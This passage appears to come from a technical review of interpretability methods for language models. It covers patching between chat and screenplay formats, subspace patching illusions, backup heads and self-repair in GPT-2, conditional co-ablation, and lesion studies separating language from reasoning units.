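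Following Quirke, the researcher also needs a control chat with the same owner, such as one in which Ana has lost her wallet. Patching from that chat should leave the gap near 4. If it moves the gap as much as patching from the exchanged chat does, the circuit carries context in general.

### Patching between chat and screenplay

An exchanged chat can show that the candidate circuit carries the owner's identity, but the researcher has to patch across formats to show that it does so only in dialogue with a user. The invented gaps below are for patching the whole candidate circuit. "Exchanged" means that Ben has lost the keys.

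| Source and destination | Gap before | Dialogue-specific circuit | General speaker tracking | Template detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged chat into original chat | 4 | −3 | −3 | 4 |
| Exchanged screenplay into original chat | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Original screenplay into original chat | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Exchanged chat into original screenplay | 3 | 3 | −2 | 3 |

A dialogue-specific circuit should carry no usable information about who owns the keys in a screenplay. Patching its output from a screenplay into a chat would then remove the owner's identity without supplying another, so the result should be about the same whoever has lost the keys in the screenplay. If the circuit tracks speakers in general, the same patch would make the model treat the screenplay's owner as the owner in the chat. Patching a dialogue-specific circuit's output from a chat into a screenplay should not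 affect the model's choice of pronoun, because the model finds the right pronoun in screenplays by other means.

Template detection differs in the top row. The special markers are the same in both chats, so swapping the lines changes nothing that a template-detecting circuit responds to. A circuit that only detects that a conversation is happening would give the same result, and a plain transcript would again distinguish the two circuits.

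The control circuit should show the reverse pattern in quoted speech. If its heads encode who is speaking, patching their output from one quotation into another with a different speaker should change the pronoun, while patching it from one chat into another should not. Quotation heads that encode only whether a quotation is open would fail this test, even though ablating them harms quoted speech. They could still be used in the ablation half of the double dissociation, but the claim about what they do would have to be narrower.

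A failed patch from screenplay to chat is weak evidence by itself, because the same heads might represent the owner differently in the two formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared two ways of summing head outputs into a vector that represents a task. One used the heads with the largest causal effect on the answer, and the other used heads whose outputs were similar whenever the concept was the same. In Llama 3.1 70B, the causal vectors clustered by question format, while the others clustered by concept across formats. So the heads with the largest causal effect on a task can be ones whose outputs depend on the format.

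If the heads serve both formats but use a different code in each, ablating them will hurt the model's performance on the screenplay as well as the chat, even though patching between the two fails. Ablating a dialogue-specific circuit would leave performance on the screenplay intact.

A successful patch from chat to screenplay can mislead too, because it combines activations that may never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, one may lie at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally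 use. If patching a head changes the pronoun in a screenplay but ablating it doesn't, such a pathway is a plausible explanation.

### Aligning the tokens

As with mean ablation, the researcher should match activations by word, not by token position. The shared sentences should also split into the same tokens. They may not, because many models tokenize a word differently after a space than after a line break.

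The template markers have no exact counterpart in a screenplay, so leaving them unpatched is safest in the main test. But the model may store the owner's identity at those markers. Two chats share the same markers, so the researcher can check this by patching from one chat to another, with and without the marker positions. If the pronoun changes only when the patch includes the markers, a patch restricted to the shared words will miss the relevant information. The speaker labels in a plain transcript, or the names in a screenplay, could then serve as rough counterparts to the markers.

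Patching only the last token, "for", avoids most of this problem because every format contains that token and the model predicts the pronoun there. But it can only find heads that act at that token. Some models also encode each token's absolute position. For these models, lengthening the scene-setting line can put the important words at the same position in both formats.

### Patching one direction instead of a whole head

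Quirke's time head moved too much context at once, and a natural remedy is to patch only the part of an activation that seems to carry the owner. Researchers often treat such a part as a direction v in the space of activations. For inputs A and B, patching from A into B along v gives:

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b)v

Here a and b are the activations on the two inputs, and v has length 1. The patch replaces the component of b along v and leaves the rest of b unchanged. A common method, distributed alignment search, adjusts v until the patch produces the desired answer.

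*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. It describes a tiny network that copies its input x to two hidden units, h₁ and h₃, while h₂ stays at 0. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal to the output, because h₁ isn't connected to it and h₂ never changes.

Suppose the researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction made up equally of h₁ and h₂. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the input had been 5, although h₃ is still 1. This happens because the patch uses the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, and the network never otherwise uses h₂.

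Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. They trained a direction in an MLP layer to encode which name came first. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by 46.7 per cent. After they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent, and patching the entire layer slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it reversed the average preference, even after they removed the part that the relevant later heads could not read.

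Makelov et al. (2023) call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such directions reflect how a network spreads information over its units, and they argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, patching h₃ alone correctly gives 5, but removing the part that cannot affect the output reduces the result to 1.8.

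That calculation leaves the shortened direction at less than length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the problem worse, but the rescaled patch gives an output of 5 again. The suspect direction, rescaled the same way, also gives 5, because only one combination of the hidden units affects the output. The tiny network therefore doesn't settle whether the test is fair.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The MLP patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they see as a failure to find any relevant structure. The patch cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, which would reduce a typical gap of 3.5 between the two names to about 1.9, so the model still prefers the right one. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so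 a partial effect from one of them can matter. That is reasonable, but it makes the MLP result evidence of a misleading contribution, not of a misleading explanation of the whole behaviour. In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues fairly object that such a direction would probably not generalise.

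The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' trained direction changed the name in about 70 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues also found that no single head in the most important attention layer ever changed the name alone. The two most important heads together changed it in less than 20 per cent of cases, and the layer's combined output changed it in about 48 per cent. This supports the idea that some of Quirke's single-head patches failed because the information was spread across several heads.

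It is still uncertain how often trained patches use abnormal pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) altered four language models by planting hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the normal test prompts. When directions trained in the altered models succeeded on a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the successes depended mainly on the planted pathways, at least when these pathways produced abnormal activity in individual neurons. The distance of a patched activation from its nearest normal neighbours did not help to identify the false successes.

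In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches relied on such abnormal activity. But on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the direction that normally carries the answer. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range, so the low figures don't prove that a patch is sound.

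For the dialogue test, a researcher should therefore patch whole heads and groups of heads before training a direction. If a narrower patch is necessary, a direction in the residual stream is safer than one in an MLP layer. An MLP direction is especially suspect if patching it changes "your" to "my" but patching the whole layer does nothing.

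## Backup heads and self-repair

Removing a circuit may do little damage even if the model normally uses it, because other components can compensate, an effect called self-repair. A backup head is an attention head that matters little in the intact model but much more once another head is removed. The best-documented backup heads are in GPT-2 small, where they help the model choose between two names.

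### Three name movers and eight backups

In indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this choice to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Other heads carry this information to the last word, "to", where it directs attention away from both mentions of John. Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

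Two more heads, the negative name movers, attend to a name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which limits the training loss when the model is wrong.

To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. To their surprise, the gap between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began supplying the name. They called the eight most influential of these the backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight resembled name movers, two copied both names about equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

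Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remeasured the same circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers changed the gap by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, or about 11 per cent. The size of the drop therefore depends somewhat on the set-up, but it is small in both studies. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

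A researcher who knew only about the three name movers could therefore have a circuit that performs the task well but is incomplete. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two copies of a circuit, either of which is enough. One copy can do the task alone, so it passes a test of faithfulness. To reveal the other copy, they remove a set of heads K from both the circuit and the full model:

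incompleteness = |circuit's score without K − full model's score without K|

If K contains every head in the known copy, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full model still works. The paper's circuit, which includes the backups, did well when K was a random set or a whole group of heads. But a search for the worst K found an incompleteness of 3.09, nearly as large as the intact gap of 3.56, so even this much-studied circuit does not account for everything the model can do after damage.

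### The Hydra effect and repair on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

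McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one layer at a time. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the most likely word in the intact model, also compensated by lowering it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

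Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary training text and looked for self-repair. They found it in several model families, but it was erratic. The model might hardly compensate for a missing head on one token and overcompensate on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain all of this.

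Some of the repair is just arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else a little larger. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then:

change in logit = (r − 1) × old logit + r × change in the head's own contribution

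Suppose the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and r is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution changes the logit by only 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, even though no other component has taken over. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, but they regard the figure as a rough guide.

They also found neurons that offset part of a head's contribution in the intact model and did so less after the head was removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. The backup name movers also copied names in ordinary text, without any ablation. A head that is idle in one kind of text may therefore be active in another, which is a problem for any test that compares formats.

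### Conditional co-ablation

Ablation in the intact model cannot distinguish a completely dormant backup head from a useless one, because removing either changes nothing. Denoising can also miss a dormant backup, because restoring its output from a clean run does not help if that output contained nothing useful.

Gong and colleagues get round this by measuring every head twice, once with the known circuit in place and once without it. They call the method conditional co-ablation:

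1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove one candidate head, measure how much the logits change, and put the head back. Repeat this for every candidate.
3. Remove the known circuit and record the logits again. These are the new baseline.
4. Leave the circuit out and remove each candidate in turn, measuring the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

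The "size" of a change is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A shift that raises every logit by the same amount has a size of 0, as it should, because it does not affect the probabilities.

Suppose that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible words and have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A removal that changes the gap between their logits by d has a size of 0.8 × 0.2 × d². If removing a backup head changes the gap by 0.5 in the intact model and by 3 after the name movers have been removed, the head's score is 1.44 − 0.04 = 1.40. Even an important head scores 0 if removing it changes the gap by 3 in both cases.

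Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on GPT-2 small by removing the three name mover heads and ranking the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by the probability that a documented backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring the heads only after the removal scored lower than conditional co-ablation, at 0.758, because heads that were already important before the removal also ranked highly.

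They also checked whether any comparable disturbance would trigger the same backup heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average of about 0.40, no better than guessing. The backups therefore seem to respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

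Finally, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. This prevented the heads from compensating, and the gap fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the scores agreed with measured repair, but the rank agreement averaged only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect. Researchers using the method on a chat model should therefore treat the top-ranked heads as candidates and test them by ablation or freezing.

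### Compensation as a counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, proposed that the response of compensating components is a fixed property of the intact model, not something that switches on after an ablation. Suppose that a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron always subtracts 70 per cent of whatever the head adds, so that together they contribute 0.9. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, and the logit falls by 0.9 instead of 3. The neuron is following the same rule as before, although the smaller drop makes it look as though the model has repaired itself.

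Deleting a component cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it gives only a single point of comparison. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then set the core's activation to

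m + λ(a − a′)/2

where a is its activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner statement, and m is the average of the two. They call λ the dose. At a dose of 1 the core is intact, at 0 it does not distinguish true from false, and at −1 it signals the opposite answer.

Ordinary ablations also apply a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose its size. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so m is 4. Setting the activation to zero is a dose of −4 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. For the false statement it is a dose of +4, which keeps the correct signal but makes it four times as strong. Replacing the activation with 4 would be a dose of 0 for both. Mean ablation usually gives a dose closer to 0 than zero ablation does, but not for every prompt. For one name mover in GPT-2 small,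 the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40 per cent of the pairs.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the right answer. These parts were "directions", such as single neurons or single channels of an attention head. For most of them, the contribution was close to a straight line, which the paper calls an affine law:

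contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is the strength of its link to the core. If γ is positive, the direction is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. If γ is negative, it is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. For example, a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, 0.5 when the core is neutral and 2.5 when the core's signal is reversed.

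Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues had picked the directions for their links to words such as "true", "wrong" and "illusion", so this ratio is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in general. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5, where the typical error was 9 per cent of a direction's range.

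That is good evidence for a smooth response. But the new doses lay between the old ones, so other smooth curves might have predicted the results equally well. The line also holds only from −1 to 1, and the response levels off beyond full reversal. All four of these models did one task with a one-word answer, which is quite different from conversation.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small. They varied the signal in two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, including five of the seven heads that the paper lists as backups. A negative name mover, a head that normally works against the right name, had by far the steepest slope, −0.886. The slopes of the seven listed backups add up to only about −0.32, so most of the compensation in this test may have come from the negative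 name mover.

### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts disagree about whether the compensating heads were inactive before the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become active when the name movers are ablated. Ahmad and colleagues say that the link was already active and that ablation only releases it.

In the simplest version of each account, illustrated here with invented numbers, a main head adds 3 to the gap between two words. The backup adds nothing until the main head is removed, and then adds 2.1. The counterweight always subtracts 70 per cent of what the main head adds.

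| Condition | Gap with a backup | Gap with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 0.9 |
| Main head removed | 2.1 | 0 |
| Both heads removed | 0 | 0 |
| Main head removed, other head frozen | 0 | −2.1 |

Joint ablation can show whether the other head is a backup or a counterweight. Removing both heads lowers the gap by 3 if the other head is a backup, but by only 0.9 if it is a counterweight. Normal ablation and freezing cannot distinguish the two cases, because removing the main head lowers the gap by 0.9 in both, and with freezing the gap falls by 3 in both.

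Real heads can be a mixture. For example, a head with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.3 contributes 0 in the intact model and 0.3 once the core is neutral. Gong and colleagues' method would rank it as a dormant backup, and Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight. Both would be correct, because the head has no net effect in the intact model and its response to the core never changes.

The documented backups could well be heads of this mixed sort. Gong and colleagues report that they were already partly active in the intact model, where together they added 0.57 directly to the gap. After the name movers were removed, they added 1.68. A head that only opposed the name movers would have reduced the gap in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation would also rank such a head low, because removing it matters less once the name movers are gone. The two methods therefore target partly different components,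 and each may miss some that the other finds.

It remains unclear whether the backup heads still compensate linearly when all three name movers are ablated. Gong and colleagues found that compensation grew as they removed more of the name movers, but they used only three steps, which are too few to rule out a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues used finer steps but left the third name mover free to respond. Varying the ablation strength in all three at once would be a better test.

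### A chat circuit that ablation misses

Self-repair can cause an ablation test to miss a real dialogue circuit. Suppose the candidate circuit changes Ana's "my" to "your" in a chat, and the model has backup heads that can do the same. This redundancy is plausible because much of the model's late training is conversation. Ablating the circuit might then cause damage of only 0.10 to chat and 0.05 to the screenplay. The researcher would probably conclude that the circuit hardly matters and move on to other heads.

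If the researcher also removes the backup heads, damage to chat might rise to 0.90 while damage to the screenplay stays at 0.05. In that case, the circuit was specific to chat, and the first result didn't show this because the backup heads compensated for its removal.

A later head could also hide the circuit by cancelling most of what the circuit adds in a chat. Removing both would still cause damage of only about 0.10. That low figure would be a fair measure of how much the model's answer depends on the circuit, but not of how much the circuit was adding before the later head cancelled it.

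### A shared circuit that looks specific to chat

The opposite error is more serious for the double dissociation because it produces the result the researcher hopes for. Suppose the candidate circuit identifies who owns the keys in every format. In a screenplay, the name ANA appears above Ana's line, so heads that copy names might identify the owner when the circuit is ablated. A chat labels turns only with user and assistant markers, so these heads cannot help there. Ablating the circuit would then ruin performance on chat but not on the screenplay, even though the model normally uses the circuit for both.

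Unequal backup can even produce a false double dissociation. In the invented scores below, the candidate and control circuits both contribute to chat and quoted speech, but the candidate has backups only for quoted speech and the control has backups only for chat.

| Lesion | Damage to chat | Damage to quoted speech |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate circuit | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Candidate circuit and its backups | 0.90 | 0.85 |
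| Control circuit | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Control circuit and its backups | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The scores for removing each circuit alone form an almost perfect double dissociation. This pattern would hold under a change of scale and with more prompts, and random pairs of lesions would rarely match it. Only the joint lesions show that neither circuit is specific to one format.

The candidate circuit is necessary for chat but not for quoted speech. Ablating this circuit alone shows what the model can do without it, but doesn't show where the model normally uses it.

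None of these studies compares self-repair between a chat and a matched screenplay, so nobody knows how common the problem is. Rushing and Nanda's results give reason to expect some difference in repair between the two, because the amount of repair and the neurons responsible varied greatly between prompts.

### Searching for backups in every format

The researcher should run conditional co-ablation separately in each of the five formats, for both the candidate and the control circuit, which makes ten searches. Searching for backups only in chat would miss false specificity, because the misleading backups are in the other formats. Gong and colleagues report that one search through the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one graphics processor with 48 prompts, so all ten would take about an hour on a model of that size.

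The searches have to use the same chat model as the final test, because further training can change which heads are backups. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on the two-name task. After three passes through the data, one former backup had become a regular name mover, and its contribution to the answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also became stronger, even though they work against the right answer.

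After the searches, the researcher can add the backups from all five formats to the circuit and ablate this larger set in every format. Ablating only the chat backups in chats and only the screenplay backups in screenplays would remove a different set of heads in each format, so a difference in damage could come from the choice of heads rather than the format.

A larger lesion can also do harm because it might include heads that handle screenplays independently of the candidate circuit. The subtraction in conditional co-ablation partly guards against this, because removing a circuit that screenplays don't use should not make those heads more important. To check, the researcher can remove the suspected backups while leaving the circuit intact.

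| Lesion | Screenplay damage if the heads are backups | Screenplay damage if they do the job alone |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate circuit | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Suspected backups | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the heads are backups for the candidate circuit, ablating either the heads or the circuit alone does little damage to performance on the screenplay, but ablating both does a lot. If the model uses those heads for the screenplay even when the circuit is intact, ablating the heads alone ruins performance, and also ablating the circuit makes hardly any difference. In that case, the circuit could still be specific to chat.

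The method produces a ranking even when there are no backups, so the researcher needs a comparison with chance. One option is to remove the circuit together with an equal number of random heads from the same layers. Another is to repeat Gong and colleagues' check with unrelated sets of heads whose removal does similar damage. If the same "backups" appear in screenplays after an unrelated set is removed, they are probably responding to general damage.

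Freezing is useful when joint ablation does too much general harm. The researcher runs the intact model on a screenplay and stores the outputs of the suspected backup heads, then ablates the circuit and runs the same screenplay with those heads held at their stored outputs. If the damage to performance on the screenplay is 0.05 without freezing and 0.80 with it, the heads were compensating, though freezing does not show whether they are backups or counterweights. Reusing the LayerNorm divisors from the intact run also prevents repair by rescaling. When Gong and colleagues did this, their success at finding the documented backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

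Freezing everything after the circuit would prevent all later compensation, but it would also prevent later heads from using what the circuit normally provides. In the two-name circuit, the heads that direct attention away from "John" work mainly through the name movers, so freezing the name movers would make those heads look nearly useless. A dialogue circuit that directs later heads' attention to Ana's "my" would look useless for the same reason.

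## Separating language from reasoning inside language models

Several groups have tried to separate language from reasoning in models, a problem much like separating chat from other text. A model might use one set of components to read a sentence and another to reason about its content, or it might use most of its components for both. Ablating components should help distinguish between these possibilities.

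The idea that language and reasoning could be separate comes from research on the human brain. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, such as writing "the dogs in the bedroom are asleep" rather than "the dogs in the bedroom is asleep". Functional competence means using language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and some idea of what other people think.

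People with global aphasia have lost almost all language, yet they may still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. This is a single dissociation, but it seems unlikely to arise because chess is easier than speaking. Brain scans of healthy people fit the same pattern, since the language areas respond to sentences but not to arithmetic, logic or computer code. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model that uses language as people do may need a similar division.

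### Language units and random units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for the division with a procedure from brain imaging. A person in a scanner reads sentences and strings of non-words, and neuroscientists count the areas that respond more to the sentences as language areas. The models read 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded the residual stream after every layer and treated each number in it as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by a t-value:

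t = (average on sentences − average on non-words) / standard error of the difference

In ten models of up to 13 billion parameters, they then ablated the 0.125 to 1 per cent of units with the highest t-values and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random units. Two of their three benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, test grammar, and the third, GLUE, tests language understanding more broadly.

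Across the ten models, the average score on the three benchmarks was 73.3 per cent before any lesion. Lesioning the top 1 per cent of language units lowered it to 44.8 per cent, while lesioning random units lowered it to 70.9 per cent. Mistral-7B normally finishes the familiar sentence when asked to continue "The quick brown fox". It still did so after a random lesion, but after the language lesion it mostly repeated the word "fool".

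Models varied widely around the average. In BLiMP, a model has to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing gives 50 per cent and the damage score is easy to calculate. For the 1 per cent lesion, the score ranges from 0.26 in GPT-2 XL to about 1 in Gemma-7B, meaning that Gemma could no longer tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Performance also fell much more on some GLUE tasks than on others. It fell sharply for judging whether a sentence is acceptable, for example, but less for deciding whether a passage answers a question.

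### Units for reasoning and for beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the procedure for two other brain networks in ten instruction-tuned models. The multiple demand network responds more to hard problems than to easy ones, so they contrasted hard sums with easy sums. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what somebody else believes, so they contrasted 10 stories about a person who holds a false belief with 10 stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign.

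The reasoning lesions had little effect. On 4,914 four-option mathematics questions, the models' average accuracy was 37.5 per cent when intact, 34.3 per cent without the top 1 per cent of reasoning units and 35.7 per cent without randomly chosen units. AlKhamissi and colleagues see signs of specialised units in three of the ten models.

One of those three, Llama-2-13B-Chat, could hardly do the task to begin with. Its accuracy fell from 29.4 to 25.5 per cent, and guessing would give 25, so its damage score is 0.89 even though it lost fewer than four points. Phi-3.5-Mini is a better case, since its accuracy fell from 40.3 to 32.1 per cent after the reasoning lesion but was 41.6 per cent after random lesions.

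On average, the belief lesions did no more harm than random lesions. The test used short stories in which somebody moves an object, sometimes while another character is away, and asked where the characters would look for the object or where it was. Scores averaged 64.9 per cent in the intact models, 60.0 per cent after the belief lesions and 60.1 per cent after random ones.

Results varied widely between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the belief lesion lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 81.0 to 64.5 per cent and left accuracy on true-belief questions unchanged at 75.3 per cent. Random lesions, averaged over three draws, gave 76.6 per cent on false-belief questions and 68.5 per cent on true-belief questions. This is technically a crossover, because the belief lesion did more harm on false-belief questions and the random lesions did more on true-belief questions, but it doesn't suggest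 that random units form a circuit for true beliefs. In Qwen2.5-3B, random lesions did far more harm on false-belief questions than the belief lesion did.

### The missing half

The study's scores fill only part of a double dissociation between language and reasoning.

| Units removed | Language tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Language units | 73.3 falls to 44.8 | No scores, but the model cannot do any task posed in words |
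| Reasoning units | No scores | 37.5 falls to 34.3, against 35.7 after random lesions |

The study by AlKhamissi and colleagues firmly establishes only that lesioning a model's language units damages language much more than lesioning random units does. It doesn't show that reasoning survives this lesion, or that the reverse lesion, of reasoning units, is effective. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that the dissociation between language and reasoning seen in humans is not evident in their models, because a model without its language units can't understand a question on any subject.

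Every task reaches a language model as text, so if the model must read before it can reason, any lesion that impairs reading would also impair reasoning. The neuron lesions by Han and colleagues did little harm, on average, to tasks outside the targeted domain, which suggests that a lesion can damage some verbal tasks without making the model unable to read. That average covers four domains, so it does not show whether language and reasoning in particular can be separated.

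The contrast with non-words may explain much of the difference, because anything a model does with real sentences but not with gibberish can raise a unit's t-value, including recognising words and working out what the sentence is about. A researcher who contrasted chats with non-words would find the same sort of units and could mislabel them as dialogue units. Contrasting a chat with a screenplay that contains the same sentences would be much more informative.

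### Outlier neurons

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle doubt that the language lesion hit language units. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Storing the values of these outlier neurons less precisely can be disastrous for a model, so setting them to zero should be worse. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation will tend to pick out such neurons because their large activations also produce large differences. The lesion would then push the model off-distribution and harm all its abilities.

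AlKhamissi and colleagues do not discuss outlier neurons, but their use of t-values weakens the first part of this argument. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 240 texts of each kind, t is about 4.4. If all the unit's activations were 20 times as large, it would average 24 and 20, with a standard deviation of 10, and t would be the same. Large activations alone therefore don't move a unit up the ranking.

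An outlier neuron that responds slightly but reliably differently to sentences would get a high t-value, and zeroing it could severely impair the model for reasons unrelated to language. The random lesions are a poor check on this because, if a model had five outlier neurons, a random lesion of 1 per cent of units would include at least one of them only about 5 per cent of the time.

There is some reason to be suspicious of the Gemma-2B result. Removing 46 of the model's units lowered its BLiMP score from 81.1 to 56.3 per cent, a damage score of 0.80. But random lesions of 1 per cent also did unusual harm in this model, lowering the same score to 72.2 per cent on average, possibly because one of the three draws hit a particularly sensitive unit. By contrast, removing 163 language units from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by less than two points on average across the benchmarks.

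A researcher could settle the question with fairly little work by finding the units with the largest activations in each model and repeating the language lesion while leaving those units intact. It would also help to replace activations with their averages instead of zero, and to compare the results with lesions of random units whose activations are as large as those of the language units. The same checks apply to a dialogue circuit that includes individual neurons.

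### Ten tasks, five models

Hanna and colleagues looked for whole circuits instead of units. They chose five formal and five functional tasks that models can do fairly well.

| Kind | Task | Example, with the right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet … are |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | Maria said that … she |
| Formal | "Never" or "ever" | The customer that the managers liked has … never |
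| Formal | Word categories | Roses are a type of … flower |
| Formal | Plurals of invented words | One trult, then two … trults |
| Functional | Indirect object identification | Alice and Bob went out, and Alice gave a bottle to … Bob |
| Functional | Entity tracking | The apple is in Box F, so Box F contains the … apple |
| Functional | Coloured objects | An orange textbook and a red puzzle, so the textbook is … orange |
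| Functional | Later years | The war lasted from 1842 to 18 … 43 or later |
| Functional | Capitals | France, whose capital … Paris |

They also ran the capitals task in reverse, from city to country. They used base models (without instruction tuning) from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Their circuits consist of edges. An edge is a connection along which one component's output reaches another component, so a circuit can include the connection from a head to one later layer and leave out the connection to another. For each task, Hanna and colleagues estimated how much every edge affected the answer. They ranked the edges and kept adding them until the circuit did the task nearly as well as the full model when activations from a corrupted prompt replaced everything outside it. For the agreement task the corrupted prompt might begin "The key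 on the cabinet". The measure is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

and they stopped at 0.85. The resulting circuits were small, from 0.71 per cent of all edges for subject–verb agreement to 3.00 per cent for coloured objects.

### How many edges two circuits share

Circuit overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, their overlap is 20 / 180 = 0.11, which was the median over all pairs of tasks. Two unrelated circuits that each contain 1 per cent of a model's edges would share about one in 100 of their own edges, so 0.11 is well above chance but still low.

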